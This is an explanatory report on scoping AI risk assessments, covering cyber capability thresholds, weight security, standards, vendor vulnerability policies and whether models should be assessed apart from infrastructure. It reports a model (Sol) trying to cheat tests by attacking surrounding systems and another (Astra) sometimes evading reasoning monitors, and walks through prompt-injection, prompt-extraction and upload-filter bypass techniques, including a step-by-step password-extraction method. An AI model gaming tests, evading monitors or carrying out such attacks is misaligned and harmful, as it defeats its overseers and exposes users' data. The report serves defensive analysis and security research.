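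The baseline also moves because it includes models that anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models were about seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones and about four months behind by another measure. AISI had put the gap at 6 to 10 months in 2025. If these gaps persisted, an open model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. However, AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

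### Capability thresholds

Developers use capability tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in their frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and turn them into working attacks without human help.
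- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In September 2026, Astra became the first model to receive this rating from OpenAI. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The rating requires protection both against criminals misusing the model and against the model attacking something on its own initiative. To test for the second danger, OpenAI set difficult tasks in which a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests in one simulated environment, while Astra never did.

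According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is also better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. When told to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. So although Astra behaved better in the tests, monitoring its reasoning became a less dependable way to detect bad behaviour.

Constantin reports that AISI considers its Zero Energy results consistent with the Critical rating. The results relate mainly to the second condition, because the models received only a goal and worked out the steps themselves. OpenAI judged both that Astra had crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. AISI tested with the safeguards off, so its results support only the first judgement.

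NIST's draft recommends that developers start before training a model. They should estimate its abilities from similar models already in use, write down who might misuse it and how, and plan safeguards to match. Before release, they should estimate the remaining risk, leave a margin for what attackers will learn later, and change or delay the release if the risk is still too high. The guidance is voluntary, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists it as still under review after consultation closed in March 2025.

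### Why the weights need more protection

Most safeguards work only while the provider runs the model. Someone who obtains the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the provider can neither watch nor intervene.

| Safeguard | After someone copies the weights |
|---|---|
| Filters around the model | Gone, because they are separate software |
| Identity checks and account bans | Gone, because there are no accounts |
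| Monitoring for abuse | Gone, because the provider sees no requests |
| Training to refuse | Present at first, but further training can weaken or remove it |
| Dangerous material left out of training | Still missing, unless the new owner adds it |

An infrastructure failure can therefore undo nearly all of the work on safeguards at once. NIST advises developers to build a model whose safety depends on secrecy only if they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft, and to adjust or halt development if they learn that this risk has grown. Publishing the weights has the same effect as a theft. NIST notes that developers can then do very little to reverse the release or prevent changes to the model, so it suggests they consider offering API access first.

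The protection that model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who take easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
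| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

A model that writes marketing copy may need only level 2, but one that can break into well-protected networks would interest intelligence services, which brings levels 4 and 5 into consideration. That model could also help an attacker steal weights from another laboratory. Greater capability therefore makes a model's weights more valuable to steal and can also make attackers more skilled.

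Some developers have linked their commitments to this scale or to similar ones. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework recommended protection broadly in line with RAND's level 2 for dangerous cyber abilities and level 4 for models that could automate AI research. In May 2025, Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The speed limit works because weights are large. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which a thief could copy in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take more than nine days, leaving more time for someone to notice. Anthropic's standard at the time was not designed to stop state programmes that targeted the company specifically.

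For Astra, OpenAI lists stricter isolation of its internal systems, encryption of saved copies of the model and monitoring of everything the model does. Its safety overview does not name the attackers these measures should withstand. By the standard of RFC 3552, this omits the most important part of a security analysis, because encrypting the copies may protect them from someone who steals them but not from an employee who holds the key.

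### Product security, public safety or national security

People who treat misuse as a product security problem point out that the provider controls the accounts, the filters and the release, and that its security staff already know how to receive reports and respond to incidents. NIST borrows several methods from product security, including disclosure policies and protection for researchers who report flaws in good faith. But a product can meet every security promise in its contract and still be useful to someone planning a bombing.

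Those who treat dual-use risk as a public safety problem start from the victims, most of whom have no contract with anyone involved. They also consider measures outside the AI product. NIST mentions fixing weak infrastructure and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder attackers whichever model they used. The case for treating the risk as a national security problem is that governments have knowledge and power that companies lack. Officials may have to keep the details of a weapons threat secret, and a company cannot easily hold off a foreign intelligence service alone.

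GAO listed its bombing scenario under national security and its grid attack under economic harm, though either could fit both categories. The choice still matters because national security officials may classify test results that a product's customers would want to see.

The same capability can also be used against other organisations. After the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Even a company that has never bought an AI product should therefore revise its threat model, because an attacker who once needed a skilled team may soon need only a few hundred dollars.

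### The cost of refusing defenders

Oathout and colleagues write that developers, students and defenders make up the overwhelming majority of people who ask AI platforms for this kind of help. Suppose 1% of 10,000 requests come from attackers, and a filter blocks 90% of those but also 5% of the legitimate ones. It blocks 90 requests from attackers and 495 legitimate ones, so about 85% of the blocked requests are legitimate. The attackers can switch to an open model, but many of the legitimate users work for employers who forbid that.

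OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's safeguards create more friction than it ultimately wants, and that they may interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It plans to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how the British government is exploring frontier models for its own cyber defence. Vetted access suits governments and large security companies, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find it harder to qualify.

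Scale AI's testers count an unjustified refusal as a failure, and they score the request separately from the answer. They rate a working scanner as medium severity if the user asked to check their own code, and critical if the user named a target. This is fairer than judging by topic, though an attacker can leave the target out of the request.

Refusing to write a port scanner achieves little, because any attacker can already get one, including from an open model. The case for refusing is much stronger for finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems, if open models cannot yet do that. A refusal then delays attackers until open models catch up, which may take only a few months, and the delay helps only if defenders can use the stronger model to find and fix the flaws before then.

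## What standards, vendors and bug bounties include

A company assessing its mail assistant can base the scope on a published standard or on which security reports the assistant's maker accepts. The scope depends heavily on which document the company picks, and several of the best-known ones were still drafts at the end of 2026.

### NIST's guidance

NIST's broadest document on the subject is the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), a voluntary risk management guide published in July 2024. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), the profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including information security, confabulation, hateful content, loss of privacy, harmful bias and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The information security entry covers both attacks on the AI system and the help the system could give to someone attacking other computers.

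The profile supplements NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", but the new name does not mean that the framework is about more powerful systems, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use this term instead of "artificial intelligence".

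*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's attack taxonomy (AI 100-2), is narrower because it leaves out failures without an attacker. It sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls: some of the training data, the questions put to the model, the documents it reads or the model itself. It treats a jailbreak as an attack on a restriction, whatever the restriction is for. An analyst can use the taxonomy to describe how someone got past a safeguard, but not to judge how dangerous the resulting answer is. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition, which focuses on agents and adds an index of attacks on them. The comment period runs until 18 December.

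The preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The third part applies even to companies with no AI product of their own.

NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026. The project is now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, and NIST's page for it still lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants at a January 2026 workshop requested consistent terminology and asked how to keep the profile stable over time.

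NIST is also writing overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including generative assistants, single agents and teams of agents. The project took this name on 20 October 2026. So far it has published a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts rather than writing text. The company with the mail assistant can already use the catalogue's controls for encryption, access and logging, but the overlay that would adapt them to its assistant does not exist yet.

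### The OWASP lists and the ETSI standard

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes lists of the most important risks for developers. The 2025 edition of its list for language model applications has ten entries, starting with prompt injection. Three others cover leaks of sensitive information, leaks of the system prompt, and misinformation. Two more concern what goes into a product, namely weaknesses in its supply chain and data or models that an attacker has poisoned.

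Of the remaining four, *improper output handling* means that ordinary software uses the model's output without checking it, for example by loading an image from an address in the answer. *Excessive agency* means that an assistant has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. *Vector and embedding weaknesses* affect the numerical index that many assistants use to search documents. *Unbounded consumption* lets someone run up costs or overload the service.

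OWASP counts misinformation, including hallucination, as a security risk even when no attacker is involved. Its separate list for agents, from December 2025, adds risks such as hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents.

ETSI, a European standards organisation, announced its standard EN 304 223 in January 2026. It is based on a British government code of practice and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal. Developers have to document their data, models and prompts, and operators have to monitor how the system behaves. The standard is about cybersecurity, so an organisation could meet it with a chatbot that gives inaccurate answers.

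The table compares what these schemes cover. The draft Cyber AI Profile and the overlays share a column because both build on NIST's existing security guidance.

| Risk | Generative AI Profile | Attack taxonomy | Cyber AI Profile and overlays (drafts) | OWASP lists | ETSI EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Briefly | No | Yes | Only between agents | Only as part of infrastructure |
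| Hosting | Briefly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | Attacks that extract data | Mainly confidentiality | Yes | Partly |
| Audit | Partly | No | Yes | Only as a countermeasure | Yes |
| Prompting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hallucination | Yes | No | Not a main subject | Yes | Not a main subject |
| Output harm | Yes | If an attacker causes it | Not a main subject | Partly | Not a main subject |
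| Dual use | Yes | Only getting past safeguards | Attacks on the organisation | No | No |

Adversarial prompting is the only risk that every column covers fully. The Generative AI Profile touches on all eight risks, but its treatment of hosting is too brief for a company to configure a server from. For the mail assistant, the company would need at least two schemes, such as the SP 800-53 catalogue for the connection, accounts and logs, and the Generative AI Profile for wrong payment dates and fraudulent reminders.

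NIST uses a wider scope for incidents than for attacks. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers both cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

### Three ways to look for threats

A list like OWASP's gives the categories of risk, but analysts still have to find where each one arises in their own system. Many use STRIDE, a method from Microsoft. They diagram the system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data moving between them. They then consider six threats to each part: spoofing someone's identity, tampering, repudiation (denying an action one took), information disclosure, denial of service, and gaining unauthorized privileges.

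STRIDE is older than today's language models, so researchers have adapted it. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three methods meant for generative AI on a small company's real system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports. They checked which of the ten OWASP risks each method found. One risk, vector and embedding weaknesses, did not apply.

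| OWASP risk | AIaaS Framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
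| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The missed risks include some of the most damaging for a mail assistant, such as improper output handling, which let the EchoLeak attack send data out through an image address. An analyst using ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI might have foreseen the hostile email but not how the data got out.

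Seven members of the company's development team also rated the three methods, based on a written summary and without using them. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores, partly because it is the only one with software that automates some of the work. All three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as trusting a wrong answer.

The study tested only one system, so it cannot show how often analysts elsewhere would miss the same risks. The researchers also had to decide which OWASP risk each finding matched, and they left out doubtful matches. The supply chain result probably applies more widely, because none of the methods can represent dependencies such as third-party machine learning libraries in its diagrams. Analysts who use one of these methods can miss fewer risks by going through the OWASP list separately afterwards.

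### How Microsoft rates AI flaws

Standards are written for many companies, but each vendor uses its own rules to decide whether to treat a report as a vulnerability. Microsoft publishes its rules for AI systems and rates a prompt injection by what the attacker can do to another user.

| What an attacker can do | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Take another user's data or use their privileges, with no action by that user | Critical |
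| Do the same after the user clicks something | Important |
| Copy a confidential model through its answers | Critical |
| Reconstruct confidential training records | Important |
| Extract another user's confidential input | Important |
| Find out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extract the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |

The same malicious instruction can therefore be critical in one product and minor in another. If it makes the mail assistant forward contracts, the attacker gets another user's data. If the assistant can only write summaries and can't send anything out, the attacker can influence the answer but do nothing else.

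These ratings are guidelines, and Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. The SearchLeak attack required one click, which would normally make it Important, but Microsoft rated it Critical.

Microsoft's treatment of system prompts is compatible with OWASP's advice that developers should not treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control, although it seems to conflict with other parts of the published schemes. OWASP gives system prompt leakage its own entry, and Vassilev and colleagues list prompt extraction as a privacy attack and point out that companies may regard their prompts as commercial secrets. Prompts are hard to keep secret, so if a developer puts a password in one, the remedy is to move the password. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that used a small set of fixed questions to extract more than 60% of the prompts for some models and datasets.

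Microsoft handles harmful content separately. It lists 11 categories, including hate speech, self-harm, unfair treatment, election falsehoods and help with weapons, but gives none of them a severity rating. It decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. Reports of a swear word and of hard-to-find instructions for a nerve agent could therefore both be "in scope", and customers could not tell from the classification which Microsoft considers more urgent. Microsoft does consider how detailed the answer is and whether the information is available elsewhere.

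Microsoft's category for false information covers content created "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". An ordinary hallucination, such as an invented payment date or drug dose, does not fit because nobody intended to deceive anyone. Someone reporting one has no category to choose, although Microsoft could still investigate, since it says its list is not exhaustive.

### The Copilot reports that Microsoft declined

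In January 2026, the news site BleepingComputer reported a dispute over what counts as a vulnerability under these rules. John Russell, a security engineer, had reported four problems in Copilot to Microsoft, which closed all four reports without treating the problems as vulnerabilities.

Two of the reports described prompt injections, one direct and one indirect, that made Copilot reveal its system prompt. The third described a way around Copilot's ban on uploading certain file types. A user could convert a forbidden file into text with base64, a standard encoding, then upload the text and have Copilot turn it back into the original file. The fourth described how Russell ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

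Microsoft told BleepingComputer that it had assessed the reports against its published criteria. It said a report may fall outside those criteria if the issue crosses no security boundary, affects only the requesting user's environment, or reveals information that takes few privileges to see.

Russell pointed out that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same methods, and blamed Copilot's problems on poor checking of inputs. If a rival product can resist an attack, the attack's success against Copilot is not simply the result of an unavoidable limit of language models. Another security researcher, Cameron Criswell, replied that such weaknesses were already well known and hard to remove without making the assistant less useful.

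Microsoft's decision on the system prompt is easy to defend because its rules explicitly exclude that case. Running commands in an isolated environment is also harmless to others, unless the commands can reach another customer's files or Microsoft's own network, which would make it a vulnerability. The upload ban is less clear. If it is only meant to protect users from their own files, a user who gets around it harms nobody else. If Microsoft relies on it to protect the software that opens those files, getting around it removes a layer of defence.

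The rules may also delay reports to Microsoft. EchoLeak combined several weaknesses, and a researcher who reported only that Copilot followed a stranger's instructions might have been told that this merely influenced the output. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep working until they can show stolen data. This makes their reports stronger, but an attacker could find the remaining steps in the meantime.

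### Google's and OpenAI's reward programmes

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders who report flaws, so its rules influence what they look for. Google started a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025. It pays most for *rogue actions*, in which an attack makes an AI product change a victim's account or data, and for attacks that extract sensitive information. The standard reward for the most serious flaws in Google's main products is $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000. Jailbreaks and other content problems are not eligible, and Google asks users to report them inside the product because it thinks they need long-term work on the model more than individual fixes.

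OpenAI has two bug bounty programmes. One covers conventional security flaws, such as a user gaining access to data or functions beyond their permissions. The other, added in March 2026, covers safety and abuse problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Staff from both programmes assess the reports and can move them between programmes, so researchers do not have to decide which kind of problem they have found.

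OpenAI's safety programme includes prompt injections by third parties, which Google and Microsoft treat as security flaws. A report qualifies if the attacker's text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to evade account bans. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes on particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

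| Report | Microsoft | Google's AI programme | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text makes an agent leak its user's data | Critical or Important | Eligible | Eligible in the safety programme if it works at least half the time |
| A user gets rude text from a chatbot | Content issue without a severity rating | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| A user gets detailed help with a biological weapon | Content issue without a severity rating | Not eligible | Private programmes only |
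| An honest user gets a false answer | No matching category | Not eligible | Only case by case, if it leads directly to harm and has a specific fix |

To qualify for a reward from OpenAI, a hijack must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. This helps its staff confirm reports and discourages people from submitting a single lucky result. However, an attack that works much less often can still be dangerous. If a hostile email works 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends ten has an 89% chance of at least one success.

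The measured rate also depends on luck. An attack that works half the time will succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of ten-attempt tests. Researchers with a borderline attack would need many more attempts to show that it meets the requirement. A rule based on expected harm would fit the risk better, but the rule would be harder to apply consistently. An attack that works once in 20 attempts and empties a bank account is worse than one that always adds a wrong appointment to a calendar.

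Anthropic has gone further than Google and OpenAI by opening a bounty programme to universal jailbreaks, which work across a whole domain. An isolated jailbreak may be hard to fix, but a universal one shows that an entire safeguard has failed.

### The policies of 264 vendors

These large companies are not typical of the industry. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They chose the vendors from the research company Gartner's product lists, then searched each vendor's website, the main bug bounty platforms and the standard file where websites publish security contacts.

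Researchers found no public way to report a vulnerability at 96 vendors, or 36% of those they studied. About 40% ran a bug bounty, and another 16% accepted reports under published rules without paying for them. The rest gave only a contact address. Just 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Companies that provide models did so most often, at 48%.

Piao and colleagues then counted how often these policies declared each kind of AI problem in or out of scope.

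| Kind of problem | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal, such as unauthorised access to data | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The summary gives 17% for hallucination, but one in seven is 14%. With numbers this small, one vendor can change the result considerably. If one more vendor had accepted jailbreaks instead of excluding them, the share accepting them would have risen from 27% to 36%. The percentages also leave out the large majority of vendors, whose policies do not mention these problems.

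The figure for harmful or insecure output combines offensive or dangerous text with software that handles a model's output unsafely, a flaw security teams have long recognised. Vendors' acceptance rate for harmful text alone may therefore be lower than 45%. Piao and colleagues also report that only 5% of all the vendors accept reports about content safety, which includes discrimination, toxic text and misinformation.

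Vendors are most willing to accept a report that describes a familiar kind of damage. A flaw that lets a stranger read another customer's files is in scope almost everywhere, but a jailbreak usually isn't, even if the same technique would achieve both. Someone who finds a prompt injection therefore has a better chance of getting it fixed if they report what it lets an attacker do.

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding problems. Seven said the behaviour was expected from a model, eight said the report would not show enough impact, and five said the results could not be reproduced reliably. Two said they had nothing they could patch directly.

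A policy that does not mention AI can still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules in its policy but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code on a user's computer. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as silent, meaning that their policies did not mention AI. They classed another 103 as restrictive. Seven of these refused all AI reports, and the rest had no reporting channel. The remaining 46 vendors explained how they handle at least some AI problems.

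Reward levels also indicate how vendors see these flaws. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI vulnerabilities, 20 paid the same as for other flaws of equal severity. Nine paid more than for most conventional flaws, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious conventional flaw.

The study covers policies only up to August 2025, so it doesn't include Google's new AI programme or OpenAI's safety programme. At that time, OpenAI accepted reports about model behaviour only through a separate channel that paid nothing. The overall shares may have changed little since then, but the largest vendors' rules have changed quickly.

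### Policies compared with reported incidents

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and failures involving AI. The incidents involved 47 of the vendors, and the set extends to the end of 2024.

| Type of incident | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 26% |
| Safety problems, failures and limitations of AI systems | 25% |
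| Misinformation | 15% |
| Loss of privacy and security problems, misuse and all other types | 34% |

Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation together made up 41% of the incidents, yet only 5% of vendors accept reports about them. Model theft and manipulated inputs each accounted for less than 10%, though companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft devote considerable attention to them in their policies.

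The comparison does not show that vendors have their priorities wrong, because the database relies on news stories and public submissions, and an offensive chatbot reply is more likely to make the news than a flaw that a company fixes quietly. Undetected attacks do not appear in it. Each incident also counts once, whether it embarrassed one user or exposed a million people's records.

A vendor can also deal with a problem without paying outsiders to report it. Piao and colleagues could not see private bounty programmes, internal tests or the work of safety teams. They suggest that vendors at least provide a dedicated way to report content problems, monitor how often these problems occur, and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm. They do not recommend adding all content problems to bug bounties.

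## Should the model be assessed separately from the infrastructure?

Many vendors accept reports of stolen data but reject reports about a model's outputs. A company could divide its own analysis the same way, with one team examining the connections, servers and accounts, another examining the model, and each deciding by itself whether its part was good enough. The four main arguments for this arrangement and the four against it concern who should do the testing and whether anyone combines the results.

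### Findings that nobody can fix

Security teams want reports they can act on, which leads to the following argument:

1. A security finding should lead to a specific change that removes the flaw.
2. Unwanted model behaviour rarely allows such a change.
3. Findings about model behaviour therefore belong in a different process.

Google's experience supports the second premise. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* why Google excluded jailbreaks when it first offered rewards for flaws in generative AI. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but its staff cannot easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have an unlimited number of them. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that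 Google kept the exclusion in 2025.

Reproducing a reported problem is hard too. When a reported prompt produces nothing unusual, Google's staff cannot tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem appears only once in a hundred attempts. In the last case, they would need 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

But the change can be made outside the model. A better link filter would have stopped EchoLeak even if Copilot had still followed strangers' instructions. In the programme's first year, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and product teams acted to reduce the problem in about one in six cases. That is similar to the rate for Google's reward programme as a whole. Jailbreaks were out of scope, so little can be inferred about them from this figure, but it shows that reports about AI products can contain findings that engineers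 can use.

Google's reasons also apply mainly to a contest that pays the first person to report a problem. A company reviewing its own mail assistant does not have to decide who found a jailbreak first. Brown and Jaycox themselves write that jailbreaks do real damage, and they planned grants for researchers to study them.

### Proof and sampling

Another argument for separation concerns how certain a result can be:

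1. A reviewer can prove that a protocol has a property for every message an attacker might send.
2. A reviewer can only sample a model's behaviour.
3. A joint report would make the sampled results look more certain than they are.
4. Reviewers should therefore report on the two separately.

The limits of sampling are easy to calculate. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

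1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A claim of less than one failure in a million would therefore need about three million tests without a failure. The claim would cover only inputs like those tested, and an attacker will look for others.

Security proofs cover protocols but not most infrastructure. A proof about TLS, for example, covers the protocol's design under stated assumptions, but not the server's settings or the program that opens attachments. Penetration testers also work by sampling, as model testers do, because they can try only the attacks they think of in the time they have.

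Reviewers can, however, check some properties of an AI application completely. If a short piece of ordinary software blocks all mail to outside addresses, a reviewer can read the code and confirm that it does so whatever the model writes. Since some results are proven and others rest on sampling, reviewers have good reason to state the evidence behind each one, and they can do so in a single report.

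### Skills and suppliers

The practical case for separation is about people and contracts:

1. Testing servers and judging a model's answers take different skills.
2. Different companies often control the servers, the model and the application.
3. Assessors should examine only what they understand and can get changed.
4. Different assessors should therefore examine each part separately.

The first premise has good support. Qi and colleagues write that security work requires people who can think like an attacker, while safety work often requires an understanding of how a system affects society. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI *red team*, which attacks the company's own products to find their weaknesses. The team has brought in experts to judge answers on subjects its own staff could not assess.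 To test an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

The second premise is also realistic. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (2026) asks governments to require model developers, the services that host models, the organisations that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control.

The third premise is too strong. A company that cannot change the model in its mail assistant can still change what the model can access, and to do that well it needs to know how the model fails. Specialists with different skills can also contribute to one analysis, as they do at Microsoft. A smaller company will usually have to rely on the provider's tests of the model, and then has to find out whether the provider tested the model with the tools and permissions the company plans to give it.

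### Priority and control over speech

The remaining argument for separation is about what the word "security" does inside an organisation or a government:

1. Security problems get priority, and the people who handle them often get special powers, such as suspending accounts, reading logs and keeping findings secret.
2. If every harmful output counts as a security problem, serious attacks lose their priority, and security officials gain those powers over what people may write and read.
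3. A security analysis should therefore leave harmful output out.

Whether serious reports lose priority depends on how the organisation sorts its reports. Suppose a team receives 1,000 reports a week, ten of them about stolen data, and has time for 100. If it picks reports at random, it will reach one of the ten on average, but it can reach all ten if someone first sorts the reports by severity. A broad scope therefore needs a severity rating that works for every kind of report, which the usual scoring system for software flaws does not provide.

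The concern about speech is harder to answer, because a team told to prevent all dangerous output has a reason to block anything doubtful, and few people outside the team can check its decisions. But the team can assess outputs without having the power to block them. A company can also limit its security team to outputs that expose data, trigger actions or substantially help an attacker, and leave rudeness and political opinions to other staff. The British government made a similar distinction when it said that its renamed AI Security Institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

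### Attacks that cross layers

Opponents of separation usually begin with attacks that need weaknesses in several places:

1. An attacker can combine weaknesses from different layers.
2. Separate reviews judge each weakness by itself and may find each one acceptable.
3. Both reviews can therefore pass a system that fails as a whole.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both worked this way, and so did one of the Microsoft red team's attacks. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team first used prompts in a language with little training data to identify an application's internal functions. It then planted an instruction that made the model write a script to run those functions. The script sent out users' private data when the team executed it. Separate tests of the model and the server would have shown only that one wrote a script and the other ran it.

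Separate reviews can avoid this failure if each team writes down what it relies on the other to guarantee. The server team might write that loading images in an answer is safe only if the model never puts confidential text in an image address. The model team might write that a hostile email can make the model produce any text. Anyone who reads both statements will see that a hostile email could make the model put confidential text in an image address. Separate reviews can therefore work only if someone has the job of comparing their results.

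### Refusals that guard data

In some products the model itself decides who gets access to something:

1. Whatever decides whether a person gets protected data is an access control.
2. In some products, only the model's refusal keeps the data from the user.
3. A security review has to cover access controls.
4. It therefore has to cover the model's behaviour.

nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, published by the security company NCC Group, gives the example of a chatbot whose system prompt contains a password and an order never to reveal it. Hiding the chatbot's answers may not protect the password. Suppose a model judges jokes, and the application accepts only "funny" or "unfunny" as an answer. An attacker can submit a joke with an instruction to answer "funny" if the first word of the hidden prompt begins with a letter from A to M. Each answer halves the possibilities,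 so five questions identify one of 26 letters, and 100 questions are enough for a 20-letter password. The model may answer some questions wrongly, but the attacker can repeat them.

The second premise describes a design mistake. A reviewer who finds a password in a system prompt should have it moved out of the prompt, and does not need to measure how often the model refuses to reveal it. So when ordinary software could protect the data, the argument supports reviewing the design more than testing the model.

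The case for assessing the model separately is much stronger when no other control can do the job of its safeguards. A model's knowledge of how to attack a network is in its weights. Once someone has an account, the provider depends on refusals, filters and monitoring to keep that person from using the knowledge. The provider has to test those safeguards as thoroughly as a bank tests its login system.

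### Risks that neither team owns

Dividing the work can also leave something out:

1. When two teams divide the work into "safety" and "security", they rely on words that people define differently.
2. Each team can therefore believe that a risk belongs to the other.
3. Nobody then assesses it.

Qi and colleagues describe how this could happen in government. Researchers call for rules on "AI safety", assuming the term includes attacks. Officials who use "safety" only for accidents then write rules that unintentionally leave attacks out.

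Separate assessments could also miss the consequences if the mail assistant enters an invented payment date in the company's accounts. The server team would see an authorised program making an authorised entry, and the model team would see one wrong answer among thousands. Neither team would have a reason to check what the accounting software does with the date.

Merging the teams that assess the model and the infrastructure would not necessarily prevent missed risks, because a single team can also forget things. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that many discussions of generative AI security overlook familiar flaws, such as outdated components and passwords left in code. A list that names one person responsible for each risk takes less work than a merger and can be used with any number of teams.

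### The same output in different settings

The broadest argument against testing the model separately is about context:

1. The harm an output does depends on who uses it and how.
2. A test of the model alone leaves out most of that context.
3. Such a test therefore says little about harm.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for this view in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious page or file. Such an email may say only that a project is due and ask the reader to click a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write any such email would also have to refuse a lot of ordinary office mail. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for example in software that scans incoming mail and blocks known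 malicious links.

Engineers who work on the safety of cars or aircraft also start from the setting in which a system will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts "downstream" safety, which engineers judge for particular roads, speed limits and weather, with "upstream" safety, which covers a general-purpose model's abilities, such as evading human control or explaining how to make bombs.

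The conclusion is too strong, because some important facts about a model hold in many settings. Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and for memorised copyrighted text. They also say their argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias and prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees that many measures belong in the surrounding system but argues that others work best in the model, and that each case should be judged separately.

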